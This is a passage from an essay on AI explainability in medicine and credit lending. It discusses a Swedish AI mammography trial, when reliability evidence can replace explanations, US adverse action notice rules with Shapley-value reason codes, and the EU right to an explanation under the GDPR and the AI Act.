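Breast screening offers an example of the kind of evidence London prefers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Half had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.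 For the other half, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the software helped them find cancers.

Epocrates, a medical reference service, summarizes the main results, as does HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The results also appear in an expert position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings.

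| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity can be calculated from the first two rows. With AI, it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. About two-thirds of the increase in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest comes from a 12% drop in interval cancers that was not statistically significant. The source of the increase matters because screening can find cancers that would never have caused harm, which raises sensitivity without helping anyone. According to the position paper, such cancers are unlikely to be the main explanation, since most of the extra cancers were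 invasive and still small. The AI group also had fewer of the more dangerous kinds of interval cancer.

The trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can use this software without finding fewer cancers or raising more false alarms, even though nobody can fully explain its scores. Using the software also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Analysing the software's internal workings could not have established these results.

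But the accuracy figures give a woman with a suspicious result only an average risk. They imply about 6 correct alarms and 15 false ones for every 1,000 women screened with AI, so her chance of having cancer is about 30%. They don't show whether the alarm in her case came from a tumour, a harmless cyst or a flaw in the image. Further tests can answer that and will usually be more useful to her than an explanation of the software, but a loan applicant has no equivalent test.

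This kind of evidence also goes out of date when the software is updated. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. This looks like an improvement, but the update could also change how many mammograms get two readers, and the trial didn't test that.

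Moving a system to a new place can have similar effects. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Google's software found more cancers than the first human reader in 115,973 past British mammograms. When 12 sites ran it on current cases, without using its results in care, the images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to adjust its threshold.

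### What people want an explanation for

Whether reliability can replace an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. If the purpose is to find errors, reliability can only partly replace it. A trial can measure how often a system is wrong, and tests in new hospitals can expose many shortcuts, but the asthma rule would have passed any test on past patients. Developers and auditors therefore have good reason to look for explanations before a system goes into use, when they have time to check each suspicion by changing the inputs. The evidence that a busy doctor can use a heat map to catch an individual error is much weaker.

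When a patient consents to treatment, evidence that a system is reliable can replace most of what an explanation would provide. She needs to know the options, their risks and how often the system's recommendations turn out well, but rarely how a network combined her test results. She also needs to know what the system is designed to achieve. Durán and Jongsma give the example of software that ranks treatments by how much they prolong life, when a patient may care more about avoiding suffering. Making the algorithm readable would not solve this problem. They recommend that such systems offer several treatments instead of one, and that doctors discuss them with the patient.

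Reliability can't replace an explanation for someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose the bank has wrongly recorded a missed payment for the applicant with both marks. Correcting the record will get her the loan if the bank uses the "both" network, but the "either" network will still refuse her because of her debt. Evidence that the network is right about 95% of applicants doesn't help her decide whether to appeal. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes determined bail decisions, and a defendant can't challenge such an error without knowing which entries the program used. An explanation for this purpose has to be faithful to the individual decision, whatever the law requires.

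Reliability also can't replace an explanation when the aim is to learn about the world. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses networks that predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, though their builders used almost no knowledge of the weather. Scientists can get a correct forecast of a storm from such a network without understanding why the storm came. Beisbart argues that to understand this, they need a correct explanation that they can reason with and have grounds to accept, and they typically don't know whether the network contains one. Even a faithful explanation of the network wouldn't be enough. The pneumonia models predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but a doctor who concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk would have been badly wrong. The pattern became useful knowledge only when someone worked out how the hospitals had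 been treating these patients.

Judging responsibility sometimes requires an explanation as well as evidence of accuracy. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, although few could fully explain how a scanner works. Evidence of reliability is a reasonable standard for judging that use. A doctor who uses a system for a purpose that trials support has acted with care, but one who uses it for something else may not have. When a patient comes to harm, though, an investigator may also need to know whether the cause was a mistyped entry, an unfamiliar scanner or a shortcut the network learned in training. The fault would lie with the clerk, the hospital or the developer respectively, and an average accuracy figure isn't enough to tell which.

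## What the law asks of the reasons given for an automated decision

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give applicants reasons for refusing credit, and people in Europe have a right to an explanation of many automated decisions. These laws settle some of the choices that make tests of faithfulness disagree but leave others to whoever writes the explanation.

### The American duty to state principal reasons

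In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice that either gives the "principal reasons" or tells the applicant of the right to receive them. The reasons must be specific, so a bank can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low.

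*Comment for 1002.9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the CFPB's example, "age of automobile". The lender therefore has to give the faithful reason when it conflicts with a plausible one.

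The law requires much less explanation of how the factors worked. A lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. For the applicant with both marks, a notice that lists "payment history" and "level of debt" would be accurate whether the bank uses the "either" network or the "both" network. She couldn't tell from it whether she has to clear both marks or only one.

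In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to such decisions. A second circular, on the notices that give these reasons, followed in 2023. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It also described guidance as generally non-binding. The withdrawal therefore removed the CFPB's advice about algorithms but left the regulation and its official interpretation in force.

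The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) changed the regulation in April 2026. Under this rule, lenders are no longer liable under the Act for neutral policies that happen to harm a protected group more than others. The rule doesn't amend the section on notices, and under one of its revised comments, lenders with special credit programmes must still send them. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a summary page for the regulation, still lists these notices among its topics.

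Lenders may not treat someone worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Shanklin and colleagues explain that Congress wanted the notices to deter such discrimination, because a lender who has to state reasons will find it harder to act on a forbidden one. Congress also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short, so that they could improve their position or correct errors in their files. Both purposes depend on accurate reasons, but the reasons that best deter discrimination are not always the ones that most help applicants.

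### Two reasons out of four

A lender with a complicated model needs a way to identify the principal factors in a refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, into factors and compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant. It then divides the difference between their scores among the factors by Shapley value and names the factors with the largest shares.

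Shanklin and colleagues test this procedure on an invented applicant with four problems: a short credit history (H), high utilisation of her available credit (U), a delinquency (D) and too many recent inquiries from lenders (I). Each letter is 1 if she has the problem and 0 if she doesn't. Her problems add to the score, which is the log odds that she will default, as follows:

added score = 4HU + 3D + 2.5I

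The short history and the high utilisation add 4 points only when they occur together. With all four problems, she has 9.5 points more than someone with none.

| Factor | Shapley value, compared with a clean record | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the delinquency and the inquiries. But correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower her score more than correcting either named factor. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with more than 6 points. Without the high utilisation, she would have 5.5 points and get the loan. She would still be refused without the delinquency, at 6.5 points, or without the inquiries, at 7. If the bank had recorded her utilisation wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check the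 entry that led to the refusal.

The Shapley values are calculated correctly. They divide the joint effect of 4 points between two factors, so it is counted only once. The falls in the last column count it twice, which is why they add up to 13.5, more than the 9.5 points she has. Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure ranks possible notices exactly as a version of the faithfulness correlation test would, so a bank that uses the procedure has in effect chosen a test of faithfulness. That choice is right if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the score. The regulation doesn't require this reading, since a notice doesn't report shares.

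Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a general solution either. Shanklin and colleagues point out that it credits neither factor when each is enough on its own to trigger the penalty. A bank that used the "either" network would have nothing to put in the notice for the applicant with both marks.

The best single corrections also don't always make the best pair. If the applicant with four problems corrected her history and her utilisation, she would lose only 4 points. Correcting the delinquency and the inquiries would remove 5.5, and correcting the delinquency and either the history or the utilisation would remove 7, the most of any pair. She would not learn this from either ranking. A lender therefore has to decide whether the notice should help someone who will fix one thing or someone who will fix everything on the list.

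### The choice of reference applicant

The reasons also depend on whom the bank compares her with. The table gives the Shapley values for the same applicant and score, using four reference applicants the bank would approve.

| Problems the reference applicant has | Reference's points | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries |
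| Short history | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Utilisation, delinquency |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | History, utilisation |
| Short history, delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Utilisation only |

Any problem that the reference applicant shares gets a value of 0, so it can't appear in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law supports comparing a refused applicant with one who only just qualified. A notice explains why the bank refused someone rather than approving her, so the natural comparison is with the standard for approval. The official interpretation also gives two examples of acceptable methods, one of which compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score. Finally, an applicant learns more about what she needs to change from a comparison with someone who barely passed than from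 a comparison with someone who passed easily. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a barely qualified applicant as the reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

I find this persuasive for the purpose of helping applicants, though it doesn't determine a single reference.

Three kinds of approved applicant are equally close to the threshold, with 5.5 points each. All have a delinquency and inquiries, but one kind has only these, another also has a short history, and the third also has high utilisation. Comparing her with each kind leads to a different notice. If the three kinds are equally common, averaging over them, as the official example averages over people who barely passed, gives history and utilisation 2 points each. But this average leaves out the delinquency and the inquiries, although removing both would also get her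 the loan.

A reference near the threshold can also prevent the notice from exposing discrimination. Suppose the network added points for belonging to an ethnic group. If the applicant and the reference applicant both belonged to that group, ethnicity would get a value of 0 and the notice would never mention it. To expose the discrimination, the bank would have to compare the applicant with someone outside the group, whether or not that person only just qualified.

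### The right to an explanation in Europe

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Its information also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment's result was the opposite. A Viennese court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what she was entitled to know.

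Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars had long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does, and that the explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision.

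The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. A polished account of a procedure that the company didn't use would not be faithful. The judges expressly held that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be intelligible enough, so a bank would not meet its duty by sending an applicant the full trace of its network's computation, however accurate.

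The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The press release also suggests that an explanation can satisfy the court by describing the system's behaviour correctly, without matching its internal steps. The two versions of the "either" network, which make the same decisions with different hidden units, could then share one explanation.

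Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from telling her more. The CJEU ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right when an organisation bases a decision that significantly affects them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it should matter most when a bank employee makes the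 decision with the help of a score.

Article 86 more clearly requires an explanation to be intelligible than to be faithful, since it has no equivalent of "actually applied" or "accurately describe". It does imply some faithfulness, because a false account of the system's role could hardly be a meaningful explanation of it. But a bank might satisfy the article by explaining that the score weighed heavily in the decision and that the employee also considered income, without explaining how the network produced the score.

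It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act still applies in general from 2 August 2026, but the main rules on high-risk systems in Chapter III apply to systems such as credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that the August 2026 date applies to it. However, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed, so a bank could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect on credit scoring until December 2027, and a court may have to settle the point.

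### Who picks the reasons

A bank and an applicant it has refused may have opposing interests, yet the bank chooses the model, the explanation method and the reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Sebastian Bordt and colleagues, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, for the concern that this freedom lets companies select explanations that are hard to contest. For example, if the bank's records of utilisation are often wrong, it has a motive to use a clean record as the reference for the applicant with four problems. The notice would then direct her to her delinquency and inquiries, and every number behind it would be correct.

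American law limits this freedom a little. The official interpretation gives two example methods and accepts others only if their results are "substantially similar" to those of one of the two. The first example compares the applicant with the average of applicants who barely passed, and the second with the average of all applicants. These can give different reasons for the same decision. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 10 for credit history, where higher is better. If people who barely passed average 20 and 15, the principal reason is income, since she is 10 points below them on income and 5 on history. If all applicants average 12 and 18, the principal reason is history, since she is 2 points below them on income and 8 on history. Both methods also require each factor to have its own score, which history and utilisation don't have when they count only in combination.

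A regulator could make lenders choose their method and reference before they see any applications, and publish their reasons. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting a test's specification and its justification so that others can examine both. Such a rule would stop a lender from choosing a different method for each applicant, but not from choosing one that suits it in most cases. If the lender used a model in which each factor adds its points independently, there would be no joint effects to divide, but it would still have to choose a reference.

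Alternatively, the law could require facts about the model's decisions instead of a ranking of factors. The bank could tell the applicant with four problems that it would have lent to her with a longer history, with lower utilisation, or with neither the delinquency nor the inquiries. This list includes all the smallest changes that would have reversed the refusal, so the bank does not have to choose a reference or leave anything out. A model with hundreds of features may have too many such changes to list, and the bank would again have to choose which to report. The law could narrow that choice by requiring the changes that involve entries the applicant can dispute or improve.

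Someone other than the bank also has to be able to check the answer. A European authority that obtains the model in a dispute over trade secrets could rerun it with the applicant's utilisation changed and see whether the bank told her the truth. American regulators could run the same check, but the CFPB announced in a 2025 notice that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, leaving more of this work to other federal agencies and the states.
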